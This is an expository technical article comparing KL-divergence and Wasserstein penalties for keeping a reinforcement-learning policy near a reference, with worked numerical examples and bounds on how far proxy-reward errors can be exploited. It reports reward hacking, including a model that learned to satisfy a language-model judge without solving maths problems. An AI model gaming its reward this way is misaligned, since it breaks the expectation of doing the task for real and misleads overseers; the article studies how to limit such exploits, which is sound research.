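# Replacing KL penalties with Wasserstein penalties: what happens outside the reference policy's support

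## What are the two penalties, and what lies outside a policy's support?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Training changes the system's *policy*, which *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines as a distribution over actions given the current state. In each situation, the policy assigns a probability to everything the system might do. A robot's actions are motor commands. A language model writes text one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time, but it is often simpler to treat the whole reply as a single action, which makes the policy a distribution over texts. Here, *output* means either a motor command or a text.

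*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the *true reward*, which captures what the designers want but is unavailable during training, from the *proxy reward*, the measurable score used in its place. For language models, the proxy may be a model fitted to human choices between pairs of replies, a rule that checks the final answer to a maths problem, or a second language model acting as judge. All of these make mistakes, and training pushes the policy towards mistakes that raise its score. In one of the paper's runs, a small model learned school maths under a language-model judge, and the true reward collapsed once the policy began to satisfy the judge without solving the problems. An output that scores high on the proxy reward and low on the true reward is an *exploit*.

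The usual remedy is to hold the policy near one that people already trust, the *reference policy*. For a language model this is typically the version that has learned from example replies and has not yet trained on the reward. In offline reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from a fixed dataset with no new interaction with the environment, it is the policy that produced the data (that field's name for it is the behaviour policy). Training then maximises

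expected proxy reward − β × D(π, π_ref)

where π is the trained policy, π_ref the reference, D some measure of how far apart they are, and β the penalty weight. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out the bargain in β. A strong penalty ties the result to the reference, which had better be good. A weak one leaves the policy free to exploit the proxy.

As Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026) point out in *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment*, this objective does not determine what D should be. Different choices produce different trained policies. The common choice for language models is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. An alternative is the Wasserstein distance, which comes from the mathematics of moving goods at the lowest cost. The two differ most on outputs that the reference never produces. The KL penalty for such outputs is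 infinite, whereas the Wasserstein penalty is finite and grows with their distance from what the reference does produce. A finite penalty could let training reach good outputs that the reference never produces, but it could also let in exploits.

### The KL penalty

The KL divergence of the trained policy from the reference is

KL(π || π_ref) = Σ π(x) · log( π(x) / π_ref(x) )

with the sum running over all outputs x. In words: draw outputs from the trained policy, take the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, and average. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*. Part of the appeal is convenience. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the log-ratio is a sum over tokens, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual implementation, which subtracts β times the log-ratio at each token and adds the reward model's score at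 the end. *ARMOR* (2026) calls KL regularisation the standard defence against overoptimisation in language models. It is not universal. DAPO, the training algorithm that serves as the baseline in that paper, has no KL penalty, and Ackermann and colleagues cite recent models whose developers left it out where the reward was a rule.

A policy's *support* is the set of outputs to which it gives positive probability (for continuous actions, positive density). If the trained policy produces an output one time in a hundred and the reference gives it probability 10⁻¹⁰, that output's term in the KL sum is 0.01 × log(10⁸), or about 0.18 nats. The term is about 2.3 nats at a reference probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and about 9.2 at 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. It grows slowly but without bound as the reference probability shrinks, and it is infinite at zero. The other terms cannot offset it, because their sum is never below −1/e,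 or about −0.37. So a single output with π_ref = 0 and π > 0 makes the whole penalty infinite, for any positive β and however rarely the trained policy produces it.

A KL penalty therefore imposes a *support constraint*, which requires the trained policy to give no probability to outputs outside the reference's support. Moitra and colleagues define their problem so that only policies satisfying this constraint are considered. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves that if the reference has zero probability of solving a given problem, so does every policy with finite KL, and the best policy under the penalty is the reference itself. Increasing the reward for success doesn't change this, because no permitted policy ever succeeds.

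The ban applies in only one direction. A trained policy may stop producing outputs that the reference produces, because an output with π(x) = 0 adds nothing to the sum. But KL still penalizes the policy for concentrating its probability on fewer outputs, even inside the support. Levine and colleagues give the example of a behaviour policy that acts uniformly at random. Every action is then in the support, but a KL penalty still discourages the trained policy from settling on the best one. With 1,000 equally likely actions, always choosing the same one gives a KL divergence of log 1000, about 6.9 nats. A support constraint alone would not penalize this choice, which is one reason they doubt that KL is the right choice for offline learning.

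### The Wasserstein penalty

Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, a survey, offer the picture of reshaping one pile of sand into another. The work depends on how much sand has to move and how far. Two ingredients turn the picture into a definition. The *ground cost* c(x, y) is the chosen price of moving one unit of probability from output y to output x. A *coupling* γ(x, y) is a joint distribution that pairs the reference's outputs with the trained policy's, and so describes one way of doing the moving. With finitely many outputs a coupling is just a table with a row for each reference output and a column for each trained one. Each entry gives the amount of probability that goes from the one to the other, the rows add up to the reference's probabilities, and the columns add up to the trained policy's. The Wasserstein penalty is β times the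 cost of the cheapest coupling:

W(π, π_ref) = minimum over couplings γ of Σ γ(x, y) · c(x, y)

Suppose the reference puts half its probability at 0 and half at 1 on a line, and the trained policy puts half at 0.1 and half at 1.1. Let the ground cost be distance. One coupling shifts each half by 0.1, at a total cost of 0.1. Another sends 0 to 1.1 and 1 to 0.1, at a total cost of 1.0. The minimum is 0.1, which fits the intuition that the policy has barely moved. But the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference is infinite, because neither 0.1 nor 1.1 is in the reference's support.

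If the ground cost is distance, the result is *W1*. If it is squared distance, the result is the square of *W2*, which is the form penalties mostly use. In the example just given, squared W2 is 0.01. Squaring makes the penalty very small for short moves and very large for long ones, and what counts as short depends on the units. Changing from metres to centimetres multiplies W1 by 100 and squared W2 by 10,000, but leaves KL unchanged. A value of β therefore means little unless the ground cost is specified.

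The choice of ground cost matters. Zhu and colleagues suggest distances suited to the task, such as route length for a navigating robot or distance between learned features for images. For text, *Semantic-Aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) defines the ground cost between tokens, so that words with related meanings are close together. In its motivating example, the policies describe a picture of a small cat. The reference answers "cat", one trained policy answers "kitten" and another answers "table". In this idealised case, KL is infinite for both trained policies, but the Wasserstein distance is much smaller for "kitten" than for "table". That ranking depends entirely on the ground cost, and a cost based on spelling would give a different one.

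### Three policies on a line

We keep the reference policy with half its probability on 0 and half on 1, and compare three trained policies that each always produce one output. Because each trained policy puts all its probability on one point, it has only one possible coupling with the reference, and the sums are short.

| Trained policy | KL (nats) | W1 | Squared W2 | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon (nats) |
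|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| Always 1.1 | infinite | 0.6 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Always 10 | infinite | 9.5 | 90.5 | 1 | 0.69 |

The policy at 1 stays inside the support. Its KL is log(1/0.5) = log 2. Its W1 is 0.5, because half the probability is already in place and the other half moves a distance of 1. For the policy at 1.1, half the probability moves 1.1 and half moves 0.1, so W1 is 0.6. For the policy at 10, half moves 10 and half moves 9, so W1 is 9.5.

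Between the first row and the second, W1 rises by 0.1 and KL goes from 0.69 to infinity. KL would also be infinite for a policy at 1.0001. Between the second and third rows, KL stays infinite, while W1 grows about sixteenfold and squared W2 nearly 150-fold. With β = 1, always producing 10 scores higher on the training objective than staying with the reference when the proxy reward at 10 exceeds the reference's average by more than 9.5 under W1, or 90.5 under squared W2. Under KL, no reward is enough. These figures are the same whether the output at 10 is a discovery or an exploit, because the true reward does not appear in the objective.

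The last two columns show that Wasserstein distances are not the only penalties that can stay finite. *Total variation* is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to the same set of outputs. *Jensen–Shannon divergence* is the average of two KL divergences, one from each policy to an equal mixture of both. Neither can be infinite, but both reach their maximum once the supports stop overlapping, so the policies at 1.1 and 10 get the same value. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) notes that the total variation between two distinct point masses is 1 wherever they are.

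*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) makes the same comparison with two parallel line segments a distance θ apart. W1 is |θ|. For every θ other than zero, total variation is 1, Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2 and KL is infinite, so none of the three shows which way to move the lines to bring them together. They wanted a usable training signal for image generators. When total variation or Jensen–Shannon is used as a penalty, the same flatness means that an exploit at 10 is penalized no more than a near miss at 1.1.

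### Zero probability and tiny probability

On the line, the reference policy gave 1.1 a probability of exactly zero, but language models rarely assign exact zeros. A model's last step is a *softmax*, which takes a numerical score for each token in the vocabulary, exponentiates it and divides by the total. The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so every finite text that the generation rules allow has some positive probability, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Invisible Leash?*. Exact zeros can return during sampling, when many systems discard all but the most likely tokens. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) also describes sparsemax, a replacement for softmax that gives low-scoring tokens a probability of exactly zero. But under plain softmax the support contains every text the generation rules allow, so the support constraint, read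 literally, excludes none of them.

"Never produces" then has to mean "almost never", and the KL penalty is large instead of infinite. Suppose a text has 100 tokens, each with probability 0.0001 under the reference. The whole text has probability 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, and a policy that always writes it has a KL of 100 × log(10,000), or about 921 nats. If the proxy reward lies between 0 and 1, the reward can outweigh the penalty only when β is below about 1/921, or 0.0011. *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (Ni, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives a general form of this result. When correct replies are T tokens long and token probabilities can fall as low as η, a worthwhile gain may require 1/β to grow in proportion to T × log(1/η), which is also about 921 for this text.

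For comparison, Wu and colleagues computed the *perplexity* (the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token) that a 1.5-billion-parameter reference model assigned to other models' reasoning on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. On problems that the reference could solve but the model trained from it could not, reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 had a perplexity of 1.24, or about 22 nats per 100 tokens. On problems that neither could solve, reasoning by Claude Sonnet 4 had a perplexity of 8.76, or about 217 nats per 100 tokens. So 921 is extreme, but only about four times the figure for text that a stronger model actually wrote.

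The 921-nat figure also assumes that the policy writes one exact text every time. If it writes that text only one time in a hundred and otherwise behaves like the reference, the KL penalty is about 9.2 nats. If 10⁵⁰ texts would work, each as unlikely as the first, a policy spread evenly over them would have a penalty of about 806 nats. KL therefore penalizes an exploit that works in many wordings less than one that depends on a single exact string.

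Sampling from the reference is a poor way to find out which of these KL divergences applies. Wu and colleagues sampled up to 16,384 replies per question, which is a very large number. A text with probability 1/16,384 has about a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of that size, and a policy that always wrote it would have a KL divergence of only 9.7 nats from the reference. Anything much rarer will probably be missing from the sample, whether always writing it would give a divergence of 15 nats or 900.

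A Wasserstein penalty on whole texts depends on the ground cost between texts, not on the 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. A policy that always writes the same text gets a penalty equal to the average ground cost between that text and replies sampled from the reference. If those replies are all much alike and the ground cost counts changed letters, the penalty is small for a version full of strange misspellings, even though its probability under the reference may be astronomically small, and large for a fluent reply on another subject.

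## Which policy is best under each penalty?

Suppose a policy has three possible outputs, A, B and C. The reference policy produces A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and never produces C. The proxy reward is 1 for A, 2 for B and 5 for C, so the reference policy's average reward is 1.3. The ground cost is 3 between A and B, 2 between A and C, and 4 between B and C. At β = 1, the best policy under the KL penalty never produces C, while the best policy under the Wasserstein penalty produces C with probability 0.7.

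### The KL penalty reweights existing outputs

Write r(x) for the proxy reward of output x. The best policy under a KL penalty is

π*(x) = π_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β) over all outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof that Moitra and colleagues give needs little more than the definition of KL. For any policy π that satisfies the support constraint, putting π* into that definition gives

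KL(π || π*) = KL(π || π_ref) − (average r under π)/β + log Z

Multiplying by β and rearranging puts the training objective on the left:

(average r under π) − β · KL(π || π_ref) = β · log Z − β · KL(π || π*)

Only the last term on the right depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So π* is the unique best policy, provided that Z is finite.

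In the example with β = 1, A gets a weight of 0.7 × e, or about 1.90, B gets 0.3 × e², or about 2.22, and C gets 0 × e⁵, or zero. Dividing by the total gives probabilities of 0.46 for A and 0.54 for B, so the average proxy reward is 1.54. A smaller β shifts more probability from A to B, but the average reward cannot exceed 2, the reward for always producing B.

Giving C a tiny reference probability instead of zero helps little unless β is small. If π_ref(C) is one in a million, the KL optimum at β = 1 raises C's probability to about 36 in a million. C gets half the probability only when β falls to about 0.24, where exp(3/β) offsets the 300,000-to-1 ratio of B to C under the reference policy. By then A has fallen to about 2%. If π_ref(C) is one in a trillion, β has to fall to about 0.11 for C to get half.

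The formula doesn't include the ground cost, so KL shifts probability between outputs however different they are. Beyler and Bach (2026), in *Weighted Adjoint Matching*, object to this in the training of image generators. They take two equally likely round clusters of points, one more spread out than the other, both centred on the horizontal axis, and reward points for being close to that axis. The KL optimum squeezes both clusters towards the axis, but it also shifts probability to the tighter cluster, whose points score better on average. With variances of 1 and 4 and β = 1, the split goes from 50–50 to about 61–39, regardless of the distance between the clusters.

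Direct preference optimisation trains language models on human choices. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep-learning theory, points out that this method uses the formula to avoid needing an explicit reward model. Solving the formula for the reward gives r(x) = β · log(π*(x)/π_ref(x)) + β · log Z. For an output like C, the fraction is zero over zero, so the method cannot represent how good C is.

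Periodically replacing the reference with the current policy does not help either. Ackermann and colleagues analyse this method, called *reference resets*. Each round multiplies the probabilities by another factor of exp(r(x)/β), so k rounds have the same optimum as a single round with weight β/k, and a probability of zero stays zero. In their experiments, the two methods looked equivalent on the proxy reward, but resets reached a significantly higher true reward. The formula describes the best policy, and training may stop short of it or take a different path.

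### The Wasserstein penalty moves each output separately

Under a Wasserstein penalty, the best policy can be described as a procedure. Draw an output y from the reference, then replace it with

T(y) = the x that maximises r(x) − β · c(x, y)

This is Theorem 4.1 in Moitra et al., which states it for squared distance on a closed and bounded space. The proof also works for other ground costs. It is easiest to follow with finitely many outputs, where a coupling is a table with one row for each reference output.

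The penalty is β times the cost of the cheapest coupling. Subtracting the smallest cost is the same as maximising over couplings, so the training objective equals the largest possible value of

Σ γ(x, y) · [r(x) − β · c(x, y)]

The reward can go inside the sum because column x of the table adds up to π(x) in every coupling. Since training also chooses π, the columns may add up to anything, and the only remaining condition is that row y adds up to π_ref(y). We can therefore fill in each row separately. Row y has π_ref(y) to distribute, and each unit placed in column x adds r(x) − β · c(x, y) to the objective. An average is never larger than the largest number in it, so the best choice is to put the whole row in the column where this value is largest, which is T(y).

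For the example at β = 1, these are the earnings:

| Reference output | Kept at or sent to A | Kept at or sent to B | Kept at or sent to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (probability 0.7) | 1 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| B (probability 0.3) | 1 − 3 = −2 | 2 | 5 − 4 = 1 |

The best policy under the Wasserstein penalty moves A's probability to C and leaves B's unchanged, so it produces C with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. Its average proxy reward is 4.1, and subtracting the penalty of 1.4 leaves 2.7. The KL optimum's reward of 1.54 would have been better only if C had been unavailable.

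Under the Wasserstein penalty, the reference probability of the destination doesn't matter. Only that of the starting point does, because it determines how much probability there is to move. Raising π_ref(C) from zero to one in a million therefore changes almost nothing, whereas it made the best policy under KL depend on the size of β in a new way.

The best policy also changes in jumps as β falls. A's probability moves to C once 5 − 2β exceeds 1, when β is below 2. B's moves once 5 − 4β exceeds 2, when β is below 0.75. The best policy is therefore the reference itself when β is above 2, moves only A's probability to C when β is between 0.75 and 2, and always produces C when β is below 0.75. At exactly 2 or 0.75 there is a tie, and any split of the tied probability is equally good. Each threshold is the gain in reward divided by the ground cost. Song, He and colleagues (2023), in *Provably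 Convergent Policy Optimization via Metric-aware Trust Region Methods*, use the largest such ratio as an upper bound on the useful values of β.

This means that the best policy under the Wasserstein penalty doesn't respond to small improvements between distant outputs. If C did not exist, moving A's probability to B would raise the reward by 1 and the penalty by 3β, so the probability would stay on A unless β was below a third. Under KL, the best policy favours B over A at every β. Song and colleagues consider the threshold an advantage because a small error in the estimated rewards will often leave the policy unchanged, whereas under KL any difference in estimated reward changes it.

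Researchers in several fields have derived the same rule. Song and colleagues prove it for finite sets of actions, and Terpin, Lanzetti and colleagues (2022), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization with Optimal Transport Discrepancies*, extend it to continuous ones. Both papers limit how far each update may move from the *current* policy, and they replace the reward with the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. When the distance has a fixed limit instead of a penalty, ties between the best actions matter. Terpin and colleagues split the tied probability between the nearest and the farthest of these actions so that the policy moves exactly the distance allowed. Mammadov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *WTF?!*, prove a version for a ground cost built from an image generator's dynamics.

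The oldest of these results come from *distributionally robust optimisation*, which plans for the worst distribution within a given distance of the observed data. Finding the distribution with the highest loss is mathematically the same problem as finding the policy with the highest reward. *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Gao and Xie, 2021) cites a result that, with n data points and a Wasserstein limit, the worst distribution needs at most n + 1 points. All the probability on a data point moves together, except that one point's probability may have to be split to meet the limit. The paper counts this as a weakness, since real data are often continuous. Similarly, the optimal policy under a plain Wasserstein penalty never needs more distinct outputs than the reference has, though the outputs may be entirely different.

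Moitra and colleagues illustrate the contrast on a line, using a reference with two equal clusters centred at −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.7. The reward is −0.15(x − 2)², which is highest at 2. With squared distance and β = 0.15, the rule T(y) = 1 + y/2 moves every output halfway to 2. The left cluster is then centred at 0, where the reference's density is only about 3% of its peak, and both clusters keep half the probability. The KL optimum, which they draw for β = 1, leaves the left cluster near −1.5 with about 11% of the probability. In Beyler and Bach's example, a squared W2 penalty with β = 1 would move every point a third of the way to the axis and leave the split at 50–50.

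### What C is really worth

Nothing so far has involved the true reward. Suppose the proxy is right about A and B, and consider two possibilities for C.

| True reward of C | Reference | KL optimum, β = 1 | Wasserstein optimum, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (a discovery) | 1.3 | 1.54 | 4.1 |
| −10 (an exploit) | 1.3 | 1.54 | −6.4 |

The KL optimum is the same in both rows because it never produces C. Its true reward stays between 1 and 2 for every β. At β = 1, the Wasserstein optimum has a higher true reward than the KL optimum whenever C's true reward is above about 1.34. If C could be either the exploit or the discovery, the Wasserstein optimum has the higher average true reward only when the probability that C is the exploit is below about 24%.

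Adjusting β does not separate the exploit from the discovery. Raising β above 2 excludes both, and it also loses the modest gain that KL gets from preferring B. The ground cost could separate the two if it put exploits further away than discoveries. An infinite ground cost for some pairs of outputs would forbid those moves, so a truncated cost can restore part of KL's ban on outputs outside the reference policy's support.

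### W1 and squared W2 charge differently for distance

In the three-output example, the costs were just numbers. When outputs lie on a line, the best policy depends strongly on whether the ground cost is distance or squared distance.

Suppose the proxy reward rises by s for each unit of distance to the right. Under W1, moving an output a distance t to the right raises the reward by s·t and the penalty by β·t. If s is below β, the best policy leaves every output where it is. If s is above β, the best policy moves every output as far right as the space allows. On an unbounded line, there is then no best policy, because moving further always raises the reward by more than the penalty.

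Under squared W2, moving an output a distance t adds a penalty of β·t². Each further unit adds more penalty than the last, so the best policy moves the output only until t = s/(2β), where s is the reward gained per unit of distance. On a line from 0 to 10 with s = 3 and β = 1, the best policy under W1 moves every output to 10. Under squared W2, it moves each output by 1.5, or to 10 if that is closer.

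If the reward changes by at most L per unit of distance, the average rewards of two policies differ by at most L times the W1 distance between them, by a bound in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016). A W1 penalty with β at or above L therefore guarantees that no policy scores higher than the reference once the penalty is subtracted. But L is the slope at the steepest place the policy could reach, which may be hard to determine for a learned reward model.

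Squared W2 has no such threshold. Its penalty per unit of extra distance starts at zero, so wherever a smooth reward slopes, the best policy moves at least a little, for any β. If the reference's outputs are isolated points, all those where the reward slopes leave the support. However, squared W2 does restrain long moves. Wang and colleagues give the general condition for a finite optimum: the reward must grow no faster than some multiple of the ground cost. Squared distance meets that condition for any reward that grows linearly, but not for one that grows like the cube of the distance. *A Robust Learning Algorithm for Regression Models Using Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2017) uses W1 because higher orders treat a linearly growing loss as having no growth. That was a drawback for robust regression, but it looks like an advantage for a penalty meant to restrain a policy.

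Resetting the reference policy has no effect under W1 but weakens the penalty under squared W2. Under W1, the direct distance to an output is never longer than the distance through an intermediate one, so any output worth moving to after a reset was already worth moving to from the start. Under squared W2, ten steps of length 1 incur a total penalty of 10β, while a single step of length 10 incurs 100β. If the reward has a constant slope, k resets take the policy as far as a single round with weight β/k.

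KL and squared W2 have similar effects when the reference is a normal distribution with variance σ² and the reward is linear with slope s. Both move the mean of the distribution without changing its shape. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey, derives the KL solution, in which the mean moves by σ²s/β in the notation used here. Under squared W2, it moves by s/(2β), so the two optima coincide at σ² = 1/2. As the reference becomes more concentrated, the KL shift shrinks towards zero while the Wasserstein shift stays the same. With s = 1 and β = 0.5, squared W2 moves the mean by 1, while KL moves it by 2 if the standard deviation is 1 and by only 0.02 if it is 0.1.

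### What each optimum takes to compute

Even with a formula for the best policy, we still need a way to sample from it. Moitra and colleagues study this problem for diffusion models, which generate images and other data by removing noise step by step. They ask which basic operation sampling requires under each penalty and for which rewards that operation is feasible.

For KL, the basic operation is sampling from the reference reweighted by the exponential of a linear function. Suppose the reward is convex (bowl-shaped) and depends on only k directions in the space of outputs. The algorithm covers the relevant region with a grid, takes the reward's tangent plane at each grid point, and combines these planes into a function that lies slightly above the reward everywhere. Reweighting by this function amounts to mixing linear reweightings, each of which is feasible. Randomly rejecting some samples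 then corrects for the gap between the function and the reward. The running time is exponential in k but polynomial in the full number of dimensions.

For squared W2, the basic operation is finding T(y), the point that best trades off reward against distance from y. If the reward is concave, this is a standard convex optimisation problem. If the reward depends on only a few directions and has bounded slope, a grid search over those directions works even if it isn't concave. If every T(y) is off by at most α, the resulting policy is within W2 distance α of the best policy.

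| Reward | KL penalty | Squared W2 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Concave quadratic | Intractable, even if it depends on one direction | Tractable |
| Convex, few directions, bounded slope | Tractable | Tractable |
| Convex quadratic, many directions | Intractable | Intractable |

"Intractable" here means that an efficient algorithm for every such case would also give efficient randomised algorithms for NP-hard problems, which few computer scientists expect. The two KL entries come from *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards* (2026), an earlier paper by the same three researchers. The result for squared W2 uses a distance limit in place of a penalty. The proof puts all of the reference policy's probability at the centre of a high-dimensional box and uses a convex reward whose highest corners correspond to the best ways of cutting a network in two, a well-known hard problem. The distance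 limit is too loose to rule anything out, so all the difficulty lies in finding the best corner.

In the top row, the reward is dome-shaped and therefore easy to climb, and a Wasserstein penalty lets each sample move toward the peak. A KL penalty restricts the policy to outputs the reference can produce, and searching those for the few near the peak can be very hard.

According to these results, squared W2 is tractable wherever KL is, and in some other cases too. For rewards with few directions, though, the guarantee is slightly weaker, because the policy scores nearly as well as the best one but need not resemble it. Moitra and colleagues conclude more cautiously that the choice of distance changes both the operation required and the rewards for which it is feasible. They prove their theorems assuming exact access to the diffusion model's internal quantities, and describe the effect of errors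 in these quantities as a largely open question.

For language models, none of these shapes is realistic. Finding T(y) would mean searching all texts for the one that best combines a high score with closeness to y. The KL optimum depends only on the proxy's scores for texts the reference can produce, but the Wasserstein optimum also depends on the scores of all other texts, including those unlike the reward model's training data. A search that is good at finding high scores there will be good at finding the reward model's mistakes.

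### The entropic version softens the rule

Practical methods often replace the Wasserstein distance with the entropic Wasserstein distance, as Na and colleagues do for each token of a language model's reply. The entropic version subtracts 1/λ times the entropy of the coupling, −Σ γ · log γ, from the transport cost. Entropy is highest when probability is evenly spread, so this favours couplings that spread the probability at each y over many destinations.

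The row-by-row argument still works. The entropy of the whole table is the entropy of π_ref, which is fixed, plus the average entropy of the way each row splits its probability. So for each y we choose probabilities K(x | y) that maximise

Σ K(x | y) · [r(x) − β · c(x, y)] + (β/λ) · entropy of K(· | y)

An entropy bonus is, apart from a constant, a KL penalty towards the uniform distribution. This is therefore the KL problem again, with a uniform reference, a penalty weight of β/λ, and r(x) − β · c(x, y) as the reward. The solution is

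K(x | y) proportional to exp(λ · (r(x)/β − c(x, y)))

Song and colleagues prove this for finite sets of actions, and show that it approaches the hard rule as λ grows.

With λ = 2 and β = 1, 98% of A's probability moves to C and 2% stays at A, while 12% of B's moves to C and 88% stays at B. The resulting policy produces C with probability 0.72, B with 0.26 and A with 0.01. At λ = 10, the policy is nearly identical to the one the hard rule gives. At λ = 0.2, the probabilities are 0.28 for A, 0.28 for B and 0.44 for C. As λ approaches zero, each output's probability approaches one third, whatever its reward.

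That last limit is harmless with three outputs, but it would be a serious problem with whole texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the natural logarithm of the number of possible outputs is about 10.8 for a single token and about 1,082 for a text of 100 tokens. At λ = 2 and β = 1, a policy that spread out evenly over all 100-token texts would receive an entropy bonus of up to 541, far more than any reward between 0 and 1, even though nearly all of those texts are gibberish.

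The uniform distribution is only one option for the entropy term. Wang and colleagues define the term relative to a *base measure* ν, which makes the solution proportional to ν(x) · exp(λ · (r(x)/β − c(x, y))). They interpret this as two steps. The penalty first spreads each reference output over nearby outputs drawn from ν, then reweights those outputs by reward, as KL would. The best policy has exactly the same support as ν. *Sinkhorn Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Control* (2026) also shows that a stronger entropy term moves the solution closer to ν.

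So the choice of ν decides whether new outputs are possible. If ν is the reference policy itself, C gets probability zero for every λ and β. With λ = 2 and β = 1, A gets 0.69 and B gets 0.31, barely different from the reference. If λ and β then shrink together while β/λ stays fixed, the ground cost drops out of the formula, leaving the KL optimum with penalty weight β/λ.

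## Which exploits does each penalty let through when the reward is wrong?

In the three-output example, the Wasserstein optimum produced C with probability 0.7 whether C was a discovery or an exploit. How much harm an exploit can do under either penalty depends on the error in the proxy:

e(x) = proxy reward of x − true reward of x

An exploit is an output with a large error e. When a trained policy π replaces the reference policy, the average true reward changes by the gain in average proxy reward minus the rise in average error. Designers can measure the proxy gain by sampling but can't measure the rise in error, so a penalty can at most put an upper limit on that rise.

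### W1 limits the error by distance

Take the cheapest coupling γ, with distance as the ground cost. Its columns add up to π and its rows to π_ref, so

(average e under π) − (average e under π_ref) = Σ γ(x, y) · [e(x) − e(y)]

Let Lip(e), the *Lipschitz constant* of the error, be the most that e can change per unit of distance. Each bracket is then at most Lip(e) · c(x, y), and the whole sum is at most

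Lip(e) · W1(π, π_ref)

*Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) proves the same inequality for cost functions. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) uses it to limit the damage from a learned simulator's wrong predictions, and calls the Lipschitz assumption indispensable because a function that can jump may change by any amount over a short distance. W1 is never larger than W2, so a squared W2 of 1 also limits the rise in error to Lip(e).

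If β is at least Lip(e), the steepest slope of the proxy's error, the W1 penalty is at least as large as any rise in expected error. Every policy that beats the reference on the training objective then also beats it on true reward, by at least the same margin. But if β is also at least the proxy's own steepest slope, no policy beats the reference on the training objective. A useful β has to be at least Lip(e) but less than the proxy's steepest slope, and no such value exists if the error is at least as steep as the proxy.

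In the three-output example, if C's true reward is −10, the error is 15 at C and zero at A and B. A and C are 2 apart, so Lip(e) is 7.5. At β = 1 the optimum has a transport cost of 1.4, which limits the average error to 7.5 × 1.4 = 10.5. The actual average error is 0.7 × 15, also 10.5, so the limit is exact. It doesn't help, though, because the proxy's steepest slope is only 2, so any β large enough to rule out harm also rules out every change.

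Lip(e) is also hard to determine. The slope of e between any two outputs that people have checked is a lower bound on Lip(e), but no number of checked pairs gives an upper bound without an assumption about the unchecked outputs.

Ackermann and colleagues argue that reward hacking often exploits sharp peaks in the proxy. Suppose the true reward changes by at most L per unit of distance. If two outputs are δ apart and their proxy scores differ by more than L·δ, the proxy must be wrong about the difference between them. They prove that the more often a policy produces such pairs, the worse the proxy must be at predicting preferences between the policy's outputs. Such peaks make Lip(e) large, which makes a W1 limit too loose to be useful.

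When the proxy's errors build up gradually, a W1 penalty restrains a policy that has to travel far to reach a region where the proxy is flat but wrong. Ackermann and colleagues instead steer training away from sharp peaks, but they do not show that this keeps the policy out of such regions. Both approaches need a sensible measure of distance, which they concede is difficult to define for language models.

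### KL limits the error by probability

The limit for KL follows from the identity behind the KL optimum, which holds for any function in place of the proxy reward. Put e in place of r, and 1/t in place of β:

(average e under π) − KL(π || π_ref)/t = (1/t) · log E_ref[exp(t·e)] − KL(π || π*)/t

Here E_ref is an average over the reference policy's outputs, and π* is the reference reweighted by exp(t·e). The last KL divergence is never negative, so

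average e under π ≤ ( KL(π || π_ref) + log E_ref[exp(t·e)] ) / t

This holds for every t > 0, so we can use the t that gives the smallest limit. If the error is normally distributed under the reference, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the smallest limit is σ · √(2·KL). With σ = 1, the average error is at most 2 when the divergence is 2 nats, and at most 4 when it is 8 nats.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the square-root limit on reward gain for any reward whose tails under the reference policy are no heavier than a normal distribution's. For somewhat heavier tails, the limit has an extra term proportional to KL. The paper also shows that if the proxy increasingly overestimates the true reward as the policy moves away from the reference, the limit on the true gain is lower than the limit on the proxy gain.

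The KL limit doesn't depend on distance or smoothness. Errors outside the reference's support don't affect it, because a policy with finite KL puts no probability there. In the three-output example, e is zero at both A and B, so the limit is KL/t for every t. This goes to zero as t grows, however large the error at C is.

The KL limit requires a finite average of exp(t·e) over the reference's outputs. Designers can estimate this average by sampling, unlike Lip(e), but the estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose one exploit has a reference probability of one in a million and an error of 100, and the proxy is right about everything else. A sample of 10,000 outputs has a 99% chance of missing the exploit, and if it does, the estimated limit is zero. Yet a policy within 1 nat of the reference can produce the exploit about 9.5% of the time, for an average error of 9.5.

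The Wasserstein limit requires the reward errors to be smooth everywhere, including where nobody has checked them. The KL limit requires nothing of the errors outside the reference policy's support, but inside it they must have light tails, and a rare exploit can make the limit much looser than it appears from samples.

### A small Wasserstein budget still buys outputs outside the support

*ReFORM* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2026) makes the same comparison for offline reinforcement learning, where the proxy is usually a learned estimate of each action's long-run value. This estimate can be far too optimistic for actions missing from the dataset. *ReFORM* proves two propositions about policies that must stay within a fixed distance of the behaviour policy.

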